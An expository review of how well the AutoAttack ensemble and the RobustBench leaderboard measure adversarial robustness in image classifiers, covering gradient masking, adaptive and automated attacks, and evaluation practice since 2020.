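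A certified accuracy of zero doesn't mean a model is weak. There is reasonable evidence that AutoAttack's figures for ordinary adversarially trained models are close to the truth. For example, AutoAttack gave almost the same result on Qin and colleagues' model as their own much longer search. But both searches rely mainly on gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that both miss the same adversarial examples.

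The lower and upper bounds must also come from the same images, or the lower bound can exceed the upper one. One of De Palma's networks for another dataset, TinyImageNet, has a certified accuracy of 32.6%, which is higher than its AutoAttack accuracy of 32.30% because the certified figure covers only 500 images.

### Can a defense always beat a fixed attack?

Tramèr and colleagues proposed an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem", which states that for any attack, one can build a defense that stops it but isn't robust. They accept that such a defense would usually be of no interest. But they argue that surviving an existing attack, even one designed adaptively for an older defense, is only a sanity check.

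AutoAttack could be made to overstate a model's robustness by taking a weak model on which attacks that need few or no gradients do badly, then adding a step with no useful gradient. Pang and colleagues' ensemble without adversarial training is a good candidate. Its true robust accuracy is zero at a budget of 0.02, but Square Attack alone left it with 88.55%. The added step could round every color value to the nearest of the 256 standard levels before the image reaches the ensemble. Rounding is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero. APGD would have no direction to move in, and FAB, which also needs gradients, couldn't estimate where the boundary is. Only Square Attack would still work, so AutoAttack would probably report a robust accuracy near 88%.

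The rounding barely changes the pictures, so most adversarial examples for the original ensemble should still fool the new one. An attacker only has to ignore the rounding when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding. The new defense is thus as weak as the old one and would seem stronger only to someone who ran just the standard test.

The theorem is false if read literally, though, because an attack that tries every allowed picture is a fixed attack and would break every weak deterministic defense. It would take about 10³⁷⁸⁰ network passes per CIFAR-10 image, or 17 billion if the attacker could change only one pixel. A complete verifier with unlimited time is another exception, because it follows the same procedure for every network it can handle and ends with either a proof or an adversarial example.

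The theorem holds up much better for attacks with realistic limits. One such attack might see only the model's outputs and have 9,700 queries. Each query depends only on the answers so far, so a defender can work out which pictures the attack would try if every answer were the same confident, correct one. The defender then builds a classifier that gives that answer on all of those pictures and a wrong label on some other allowed picture, so the attack finds nothing. If the attack makes random choices, the defender has to put the wrong label on a picture the attack is unlikely to try, which is easy with 10³⁷⁸⁰ to choose from. Gradients don't help the attacker either, since the defender can make the outputs flat around each picture the attack would try.

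This argument doesn't cover programs that read the network's weights, as verifiers do, but an argument from computational complexity does. De Palma notes that exact verification is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case. An attack that ran quickly on every network and never missed an adversarial example would be such an algorithm. If none exists, as most computer scientists believe, every fast attack must miss adversarial examples on some networks.

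Both arguments show that bad cases exist, but not how often a researcher would run into one by accident. The models in the 2020 study were a fairly favorable test in this respect, because nearly all their designers had finished before AutoAttack came out. Someone who tries ten ideas today and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may, without intending to cheat, pick one that scores well only because AutoAttack happens to work badly on it.

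### A minimal test

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as "the ultimate adversarial attack". They recommended it as one part of a standard evaluation because it had performed well on all the models they tried, needed no tuning, and took fairly little compute.

A standard attack gives an upper bound on a defense's robustness, which makes it a sound test for false claims. Authors can use it to find out that a claim is false before they publish, but a defense that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues agree that authors should run a standard attack to show that simple methods don't work, although they would put the results in an appendix and use the main part of the paper for adaptive attacks. They also point out that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to some defenses, such as those that detect and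 reject adversarial examples, and that it only partly broke two defenses that they broke completely.

Croce and Hein also used their results to identify the most robust defenses, but the results support this use less well, because comparing two upper bounds doesn't settle which model is more robust. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues' model scored 3.5 points higher than Alayrac and colleagues', but a new attack that lowered the first model's accuracy by 4 points and left the second's unchanged would reverse the order. A ranking is certain only when one model's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. This happened once in the study. Zhang and colleagues' MNIST model has a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and the runner-up kept only 92.83% under AutoAttack, so no future attack with the same perturbation budget can change which of the nine models ranks first.

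## Where has the ensemble itself overestimated robustness?

AutoAttack's largest known overestimates of robustness are for defenses that add something to the classifier at test time, such as a detector, a random change to the image, or a layer with discontinuous output. Researchers found these errors by attacking the same defenses in other ways. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks have lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy estimates by about one percentage point at most.

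### Four defenses that both teams attacked

Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks by hand for thirteen defenses, and Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on four of them. The two teams didn't always attack the same network or use the same budget, so the table lists the network and budget for each team. All the models classify CIFAR-10 images, and all the attacks are bounded in the maximum norm.

| Defense | AutoAttack: model and budget | Accuracy left | Adaptive attack: model and budget | Accuracy left |
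|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | DenseNet-121, 0.031 | 18.50% | ResNet-18 with adversarial training, 8/255 | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | inventors' model, 8/255, 1,000 images | 18.2% | inventors' model (ResNet-18), 8/255 | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | inventors' model, 8/255, 1,000 images | 26.3% | inventors' model (ResNet-18), 8/255 | 32% |
| Ensemble diversity | three networks, 0.02 | 0.00% | three ResNet-20 networks, 0.01 | 0% |
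| Max-Mahalanobis | ResNet-110, 8/255 | 0.00% | unspecified network, 0.031 | under 0.5% |

Ensemble diversity and Max-Mahalanobis fell to both attacks, although reaching zero at a budget of 0.01 is harder than reaching it at 0.02.

ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, is only weak evidence on whether AutoAttack overestimates robustness. On the version without adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack left accuracy 3 points lower than AutoAttack did, but it averaged 40 gradients at each step, twice as many as AutoAttack. AutoAttack's figure also has a margin of error of about 2.4 points because it comes from only 1,000 images. On the version with adversarial training, AutoAttack left accuracy almost 6 points lower than the adaptive attack did. The original attack left 35% accuracy on Tramèr and colleagues' copy of the network without adversarial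 training, while Croce and Hein list a reported accuracy of 40.8%, so the two teams may have received different networks.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that AutoAttack only partly broke two defenses that they had broken completely. One is k-winners-take-all and the other must be ME-Net, though ME-Net kept 15% accuracy under their attack, which is not a complete break. They couldn't get accuracy below 10% even when they removed the random step and attacked the classifier alone, so training on damaged images seems to have made the classifier somewhat robust.

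### Smoothing out the jumps

The gap is much larger for k-winners-take-all, a defense whose output jumps as the image changes. Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated without steady progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the difference between the top two logits while changing an image by at most 0.1% in a random direction. The difference stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and stayed constant again.

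They followed the average loss over many nearby images, which changes gradually even when the loss itself jumps. Suppose the loss is 1 when a pixel's red value is below 121 and 3 otherwise, and the value is now 120. The slope at 120 is zero, but the loss rises from 1 at 118 to 3 at 122. An attacker who compares those two points gets a slope of 2/4, or 0.5, and knows to raise the value.

Testing all 3,072 color values separately would take 6,144 queries per step. Attackers usually change all of them at once with random noise δ. With M queries in pairs on opposite sides of the image, the standard estimate is

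$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M/2}\left[L(x+\delta_i) - L(x-\delta_i)\right]\delta_i$$

where L is the loss and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each pair pushes the estimate toward the side with the higher loss, and a larger difference pushes it harder. PGD then follows the sign of the result as usual.

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps, using 20,000 random changes per step with σ = 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0.16% on the adversarially trained network, for which the defense's inventors had claimed 50.0%, and to zero on a network without adversarial training. Their main text describes the method as using loss differences, but the formula in their appendix averages gradients at the noisy points. Averaging gradients leaves out the jumps no matter how many points it covers, so the main text probably describes what they ran more accurately.

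AutoAttack has no equivalent of the smoothing attack. It averages 20 gradients for randomized models, but it computes them all at the same point, so they would be identical on a deterministic model. Square Attack compares the loss on both sides of a jump, but it uses only 5,000 queries per image, while the smoothing attack uses about 2 million. This difference in computation explains part of the gap, and the longer run of Square Attack that Croce and Hein tried had already brought their model down to 8.0%.

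### The argument over automation

Tramèr and colleagues claimed in their NeurIPS 2020 submission that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Two reviewers cited AutoAttack as a counterexample. One asked whether the failures could be condensed into a few automated strategies, and why black-box attacks that only query the model wouldn't break all thirteen defenses in the paper. The other pointed out that PGD with better settings had broken many of the defenses, which an automatic tool should also be able to do, and asked how many of the thirteen really needed a carefully designed attack.

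Tramèr and colleagues thought that the ensemble diversity defense needed no special attack. EMPIR, another of the thirteen defenses, needed only a small change to the attack, but a person had to make it. EMPIR has three networks of different numerical precision vote on the label, and a majority vote gives an attacker no smooth score to follow. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this, replaced the vote with the average of the three networks' probabilities, and ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031.

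In their reply to the reviewers, the authors cited the results on k-winners-take-all and ME-Net. They added that their attacks had beaten AutoAttack on two more of the thirteen defenses, where they ran the comparison themselves, but gave no figures for these. They also argued that AutoAttack's good record came mostly from adversarially trained models, which classify images in the ordinary way and so rarely need a special attack. They did not consider black-box attacks a substitute, because these routinely fail against randomized defenses.

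Their other objection was that many defenses don't fit AutoAttack at all. Five of the thirteen try to detect adversarial examples, one of them in speech recordings. Another protects against attacks that change only a few pixels, which AutoAttack was not built to perform.

A detector by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann illustrates the difficulty. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits then change in an unusual way. It can notice PGD's images by their abnormally high confidence, and FAB's by how easily noise changes their labels. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary picture x* from another class and altered the attacked image x′ to make its logits match, by minimizing

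$$\lVert z(x') - z(x^*)\rVert_2^2$$

An altered cat picture then has nearly the same logits as an ordinary dog picture, so there is little difference for the detector to measure. The claimed detection rate was 71.4% at a budget of 8/255. This attack reduced it to 17%, and to zero when the attack also averaged over the detector's noise.

Both reviewers accepted the reply. The authors had called AutoAttack a strong baseline, so the two teams disagreed less than the reviews suggested.

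### Searching for an attack automatically

In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate part of what Tramèr and colleagues had done by hand. They noticed that most adaptive attacks reuse the same few techniques, so they wrote a program that searches through combinations of them. It can choose among eight attacks, their settings and several losses. It can also remove a layer that blocks gradients, or replace that layer with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Images found using the modified network count only if they also fool the original defense.

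The search first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, tests the best 16 on 200 images, and tests the best four of those on 400. The winner becomes the first attack in a sequence. The search repeats this on the images that have withstood every attack in the sequence so far, until it has three attacks.

Yao and colleagues used an automated search to find an attack suited to each of 24 CIFAR-10 models, then compared these attacks with AutoAttack. On ten of the models, the new attacks found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images.

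| Defense | Budget | AutoAttack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues: rejects images with low confidence | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Guo and colleagues: transforms the image | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| JEM with JPEG compression and altered output scores | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| JEM with random rotation | 8/255 | 22.29% | 13.45% |
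| k-winners-take-all | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| Adversarially trained network with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Hu and colleagues: detector | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% |
| Metzen and colleagues: detector | 4/255 | 6.17% | 3.04% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% |

All ten defenses do something unusual to the image or inside the network when classifying, or reject some images. None is an ordinary network that differs only in its training. The ten include only five published defenses, because three are versions of the same one, k-winners-take-all, and Yao and colleagues built another three by adding components to existing models.

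AutoAttack was not made to attack the three detectors in the comparison, since it tries to change the label without trying to avoid rejection. The 77.64% for Stutz and colleagues' defense would also have misled few people, because they had already reached 31.6% with their own adaptive attacks. The search reduced measured robustness to 39.54% with its usual three attacks and needed eight to reach 26.87%.

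Extra computation explains much of another large gap. With the standard time limit, the search lowered the measured robustness of the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model at 4/255 by only 1.35 points. Yao and colleagues got the figure of 17.70% after raising the limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack. That attack ran for 2,280 minutes, after 1,548 minutes of searching, while AutoAttack took 157 minutes. AutoAttack's fixed length makes its results easy to compare, but the software stops at the same point even when more computation would have broken the model.

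The comparison favored AutoAttack in one respect. Some of the 24 defenses contain steps with no usable gradient, so Yao and colleagues added smooth approximations of those steps to AutoAttack to make its gradient-based attacks work. The unmodified software would have given higher robustness estimates for those models.

The last row of the table is a k-winners-take-all model that Yao and colleagues treat as the one the smoothing attack had reduced to 0.16%. If it is the same network, AutoAttack overestimated its robustness by about 5 points, not the 18 that a comparison of the two original papers suggests. On their ensemble diversity model, by contrast, AutoAttack left 4.14% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), so it might not have reached zero at the smaller budget of 0.01 that Tramèr and colleagues used.

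The search was also weaker than hand-designed attacks on two defenses. It left the k-winners-take-all model with 2.31% robust accuracy and Hu and colleagues' detector with 3.07%, while the hand-designed attacks left 0.16% and zero. For the k-winners-take-all model, Yao and colleagues had deliberately removed the smoothing method from the search to see whether the program could find another way to break the model. They expected experts to keep inventing new kinds of attack and the program to take over the trial and error.

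### A harmless-looking front end

The ensemble's largest overestimate so far was on a model with no obvious obstacle to gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an existing classifier. The denoising network is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a direct path that carries the image past the intermediate layers and normally helps gradients flow. The researchers froze the classifier and trained only the denoising network on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with tiny updates.

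The combined model classified clean images as well as before and resisted nearly every gradient-based attack. An attacker could easily bypass this resistance because the front end barely changes the image. Boytsov and colleagues ran AutoAttack's own APGD attacks on the classifier alone, then fed the altered images to the combined model.

The table shows results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255. The classifiers behind the front ends were adversarially trained at the budget in the second column. Each randomized model picks one of three such networks at random every time it runs.

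| Model | Training budget | Clean accuracy | After gradient-based attacks | After Square Attack too | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Single | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| Randomized | 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Randomized | 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

On the single model trained at 2/255, Square Attack caught more than half of what the gradient-based attacks had missed, but the combined score was still almost 26 points too high. On the randomized version, it was more than 72 points too high.

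Randomness alone was not enough to make AutoAttack overestimate robustness. Boytsov and colleagues also built randomized models from three adversarially trained networks of different designs, without front ends. These models kept 29% to 47% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the individual networks' average under PGD. AutoAttack failed when the front end stopped its gradient-based attacks and the random choice of network stopped Square Attack.

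This mistake is easy to make with the software. Its version for randomized models contains only the APGD attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square Attack themselves to get the figures above. If a user runs the standard version on a randomized model, the software prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues found easy to miss.

The effect appeared every time the researchers tried this gentle training, on three datasets and with several kinds of network, though they don't fully explain why it hides the gradients so well. They were not proposing a defense, and their results are some evidence that a researcher could accidentally build a model that defeats AutoAttack.

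With ordinary classifiers behind the front end, the full set of attacks was much more effective against single models. Gradient-based attacks left a CIFAR-10 model with 75% accuracy, but Square Attack reduced it to about 1%. On ImageNet, where the images are much larger, Square Attack left one model with about 21% accuracy, while the bypassing attack reduced it to zero.

### Purifiers and other recent defenses

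A purifier is meant to clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to the image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise in many small steps, ideally along with the attacker's changes. This combines two difficulties from the earlier cases. The attacker has to compute gradients through a long chain of steps, and the result varies from run to run, which weakens Square Attack.

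*DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack on these defenses and tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Most earlier purifiers used a short diffusion process and turned out to be vulnerable. A longer process adds more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images. Robust accuracy was highest at a moderate length, partly because gradients are easier to compute through a short process. This result is hard to interpret because a moderate length may owe some of its advantage to making the attack harder to run without making the classifier safer.

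*Keep It Real* (2025) tested purifiers that compress and reconstruct an image. One, Hyperprior, masked its gradients, and its robust accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. Two others, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little robust accuracy. Against one of these two, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or close to it, which suggests that the purifier's gradients were mostly usable. But at the larger budget of 16/255, an attack that approximated the gradients with a second network sometimes did better, so this purifier may also mask its gradients to some extent.

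A defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" applies random processing to images before classifying them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found severe gradient masking in it, and reported that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of the problem. One test plots the loss around an image, and the plot was full of spikes where an attack that follows gradients would get stuck. Holding the random choices constant made the surface much smoother but left a substantial local minimum, so randomness was only part of the problem.

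An attack can fail even with no effective limit on how much it changes the image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested attacks on a ResNet-20 at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so accuracy should be zero. With the cross-entropy loss, PGD, PGD with momentum, and APGD all left accuracy above zero, and PGD with momentum left 16% on one model. These were failures of individual attacks, not of the full AutoAttack set, but they show that APGD's automatic step size can't make up for a loss with poor gradients.

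### Where the error has been small

AutoAttack's estimates have held up best for ordinary classifiers whose only defense is how they were trained. Yao and colleagues tested five leading models of this kind, with robust accuracies of 57% to 63%. Their search lowered AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.08 points, and on one model its figure was 0.02 points higher than AutoAttack's. Another team had searched for better sequences of attacks on adversarially trained models and reported improving on AutoAttack by up to 1 point.

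The error was also small on some models whose training had made the usual cross-entropy attacks unreliable. The search lowered the score of one of the five, a version of GAIRAT, by only 0.08 points. GAIRAT concentrates training on images near the decision boundary. For feature scattering, whose own paper had overstated its robustness by more than 20 points, Yao and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 36.74% with AutoAttack and 37.11% with the search.

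AutoAttack can still greatly overestimate the robustness of an adversarially trained model if the defense also changes how the network classifies. The k-winners-take-all model that fell from 64.91% to 17.70% had adversarial training, and so did the classifiers behind the front ends with the largest gaps.

Even on the five leading models, every attack the search found was a variation of APGD, which AutoAttack already includes. The tiny differences between their results are therefore weaker evidence of AutoAttack's accuracy than they seem.

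## How did evaluation practice change afterwards?

Within a few months of the study's release, people proposing new defenses were running AutoAttack and reporting its score as their main result. By the end of 2020, the protocol had become the basis for a leaderboard with admission rules.

### From a list to a leaderboard

Croce and Hein kept public lists of AutoAttack results with their code. In October 2020 these became the starting point for RobustBench, a website that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy and offers many of them for download. Croce and Hein updated both RobustBench and the old CIFAR lists until September 2021, when they stopped maintaining the lists.

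RobustBench fixes the perturbation budget in advance, whereas the 2020 study attacked each model at the budget its inventors chose. In the maximum norm, the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. To join the leaderboard, researchers need a public paper and must submit their trained network, and the RobustBench team runs AutoAttack on it. If they supply only a score, the team marks the entry as unverified and may later delete it.

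In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues also gave three grounds for excluding defenses from the benchmark, all meant to keep out those that make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

The first is a gradient that is zero for most inputs, as happens when a defense rounds pixel values. Gradient-based attacks then fail unless somebody finds a smooth approximation for that particular defense, and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker. Croce and colleagues also knew of no competitive defense that relied on zero gradients alone.

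The second is randomness. Averaging gradients over several runs often works but sometimes isn't enough, and robust accuracy means something different when a model's answer can change between runs.

The third is an optimization loop at inference time, where the model solves a small search problem for every image before classifying it. Computing gradients through this loop is very hard or takes a lot of compute, and attackers usually need a loss function designed for that specific defense.

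These rules exclude all three randomized defenses from the 2020 study. They are much less effective at excluding the 13 deterministic models with large drops, most of which are ordinary networks with gradients that are usable but sometimes misleading. The k-winners-take-all model, for example, was on the leaderboard. For models like these, RobustBench depends on having strong enough attacks.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the rules could bias the leaderboard against some kinds of research, and promised to lift them if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses. They preferred a narrower leaderboard to one with badly inflated scores.

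They also invited others to attack the listed models with any method. If an outside attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column. A copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a small network with 58.63% accuracy under AutoAttack and 58.50% once an additional attack by the network's inventors was counted.

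### Automatic warnings

In September 2021 Croce and Hein added checks to the AutoAttack code that warn users when its score may be unreliable. One check now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, or 20 images in 10,000. It was based on the k-winners-take-all model, on which Square Attack had beaten the gradient-based attacks by more than 10 points. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random restarts instead of one, the model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

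The other checks test for violations of the three admission rules. Croce and colleagues discuss the remedies below for each kind of defense.

| What triggers the warning | What the user should do |
|---|---|
| Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points | Design an adaptive attack, or at least restart Square Attack many times |
| The model is randomized | Use the version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients per step, and an adaptive attack if that falls short |
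| The gradient is zero | Use a smooth approximation of the blocking step, or a gradient-free attack |
| The model runs an optimization loop | Design an attack for that defense |

When the leaderboard paper came out, the Square Attack warning had appeared only for the k-winners-take-all model. It would probably appear far more often on MNIST, where Square Attack is usually the strongest of the four attacks even against ordinary adversarially trained models, but RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard.

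Users can't tell from the warning how large the error is. Square Attack gained only 1.6 points on the randomized model by Boytsov and colleagues, even though the model's score was more than 70 points too high. Anyone who uses the version of AutoAttack recommended for randomized models won't see the warning, because that version leaves out Square Attack.

### Reported figures after the study

The last version of the old public list has 44 CIFAR-10 models for the maximum norm. Twenty-five come from the 2020 study, and only one of those, by Qin and colleagues, had a reported accuracy within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. The other 19 are additions, and 17 of them have a reported accuracy. Twelve of those 17 are within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's figure, including seven that match it exactly, with the same number of the 10,000 test images classified correctly in both evaluations.

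The table shows three of the close matches and all five exceptions.

| Model | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, largest network | 65.87% | 65.88% | −0.01 |
| Wu and colleagues, with extra data | 60.04% | 60.04% | 0.00 |
| Pang and colleagues, third 2020 paper | 54.39% | 54.39% | 0.00 |
| Zhang and colleagues, friendly adversarial training | 54.36% | 53.51% | 0.85 |
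| Chen and colleagues | 54.64% | 51.56% | 3.08 |
| Huang and colleagues | 58.03% | 53.34% | 4.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | 65.04% | 56.29% | 8.75 |
| Jin and Rinard | 71.22% | 1.35% | 69.87 |

All five exceptions date from or before March 2020, when Croce and Hein released the first version of their study. The drop for Jin and Rinard's defense is larger than any in the study itself. Its reported 71.22% would have put it first on the list by more than 5 points, but its AutoAttack result put it third from last.

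The list probably makes the change look more complete than it was, because authors could ask Croce and Hein to add their models, and someone whose defense had just failed against AutoAttack had little reason to ask. Reported robust accuracy was also a bit further from AutoAttack's measurements on CIFAR-100, where Gowal and colleagues reported 37.70% for their best model and AutoAttack measured 36.88%.

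### What agreement proves

Two figures that agree to the last image almost certainly came from the same program. When Croce and Hein got 60.04% for a model whose authors had also reported 60.04%, they confirmed that the authors had run AutoAttack correctly and supplied the right network. This check was useful because several of the older comparisons involved a different trained network or only part of the test set. But it didn't independently test the model's robustness, because if AutoAttack misses an adversarial example when the authors run it, it will very probably miss it again when somebody else does.

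Gowal and colleagues' 65.87% is slightly better evidence because they combined AutoAttack with a multi-targeted attack, like the one Qin and colleagues had used. The extra attack fooled the model on one more image than AutoAttack alone. But it also follows gradients, so both attacks could easily miss the same adversarial examples.

Before 2020, the main danger was that researchers would test their defenses with a weak attack. Now that everyone uses the same attack, they can choose a defense that happens to do well against it. Croce and colleagues called this "overadaptation", and it was one reason they invited outside attacks for RobustBench. This safeguard works only if people write such attacks. RobustML, an earlier site, relied entirely on attacks submitted by volunteers, and Croce and colleagues wrote that too few came in.

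### Is 8/255 a realistic attack?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) criticized the benchmark's test conditions in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They argued that changes of 8/255 are so strong that even a simple detector catches them, and that results on tiny CIFAR-10 images don't carry over to larger ones.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It passes the strength of each pattern to an ordinary classifier trained to separate altered from unaltered images. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and the detector missed it. The table shows this success rate for the version of the detector that sees only the image, with a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) as the classifier. Both ImageNet columns use shrunken copies of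 the photographs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 11.00% | 4.33% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 11.67% | 4.33% |
| DeepFool | 53.33% | 53.00% | 48.33% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.67% | 48.33% | 46.00% |

All four attacks fooled the networks on more than 99% of images when no detector was used. With the detector added, AutoAttack almost never succeeded on CIFAR-10, and it did worse on larger ImageNet images than on smaller ones. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that fools the network, got past the detector about half the time. Lorenz and colleagues also tried AutoAttack at smaller budgets and still found it easier to detect than the best alternatives.

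I think these results are less relevant to RobustBench than the title suggests. The networks were all undefended, so an attack that minimizes its changes could succeed with a tiny one. A robust network often forces the attacker to use much more of the perturbation budget, and this experiment doesn't measure how detectable those larger changes would be. The first of AutoAttack's four attacks, APGD with cross-entropy, also succeeds on nearly every input when the network is undefended, so the AutoAttack row mostly tests that one attack. That would explain why it looks so much like the PGD row.

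None of the attacks tried to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten detectors in 2017 with attacks that took them into account, and there is no obvious reason a fixed Fourier detector would fare better.

The detector also raised false alarms, rejecting about 8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 34% of the small ImageNet ones, judging from Lorenz and colleagues' published scores. A second version, which also uses the network's internal features, did much better on the small ImageNet images. It detected almost all of AutoAttack's changes and rejected only about 0.3% of unaltered images.

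The broader point about realism is harder to dismiss, and Croce and colleagues concede part of it in the RobustBench paper. They call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and write that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They defend the budgets by arguing that a change this small shouldn't alter what the picture shows. The 2024 revision of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* adds that people can spot AutoAttack's changes too, but a classifier should still handle a visible change that leaves a cat looking like a cat.

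*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, cites criticism of AutoAttack as one reason for measuring robustness with PGD and a one-step attack instead. The other reason is that AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. A smaller perturbation budget would have been safer than a weaker attack, because gradient masking can defeat weaker attacks more easily. The paper does include AutoAttack results as a check.

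### Testing the attacks

A standard protocol also depends on everyone running the same code. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested this by ranking attacks instead of defenses. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, limiting each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The implementations came from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code.

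They compared attacks over a whole range of budgets. For each attack, they plotted robust accuracy against the budget and measured the area A under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They then did the same for an imaginary best attack that uses the smallest successful change found by any of the implementations on each image, giving an area A*. The attack's optimality is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

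where ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack leaves no accuracy. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the best attack reaches zero at a budget of 10/255. In units of 1/255, ρε₀ is 9. If A* is 4 and A is 5, optimality is 4/5, or 80%.

In the maximum norm on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD came first with an average optimality of 97.6%, just ahead of untargeted APGD with 97.5%. This is good evidence for using APGD as AutoAttack's main component. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which supports running several. But the ranking covers only the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested. They left out gradient-free attacks, so they didn't test Square Attack or AutoAttack as a whole.

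The differences between implementations of the same attack were much larger. The ART library's version of APGD scored 77.5% on the test where the original scored 97.5%. Under the norm that adds up the changes to all the pixel values, ART's version scored 26% and the original 90.9%. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which uses up the allowed passes before the attack can look for smaller changes, so the limit on passes explains some of this gap. On ImageNet, however, the original scored only 39.1% in the maximum norm, compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses DLR.

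A paper that says only "we attacked the model with APGD" should also say which implementation it used. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues extend this point to regulation. The European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a certificate based on a faulty implementation of an attack could be worthless. They now publish their ranking of attacks as an online leaderboard.

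### The leaderboard since 2020

The table shows how the best CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 have improved. It uses a 2025 copy of the *RobustBench* model list (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) and names each model after the people who proposed it.

| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
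| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best robust accuracy rose by about 14 points in five years. In the 2020 study, clean accuracy above 90% accompanied badly inflated claims. Clean accuracy has also risen since then, so a figure above 90% is no longer a warning sign by itself.

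The second-place model in the 2025 copy of the leaderboard, with 73.10%, uses MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the features of an already trained network. MeanSparse is a good example of why the leaderboard needs outside attacks. Adding it to Peng and colleagues' network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. But the leaderboard, which ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, lists the modified network at 68.94%, below the original network. The lower figure presumably comes from an attack that takes MeanSparse into account.

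AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard test in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and colleagues had promised to replace it with any attack that needed no tuning, took about as much computation and consistently did better on a wide range of models. A new attack can do only slightly better than AutoAttack on the ordinary adversarially trained networks that fill the leaderboard, as Yao and colleagues found with their automated search.
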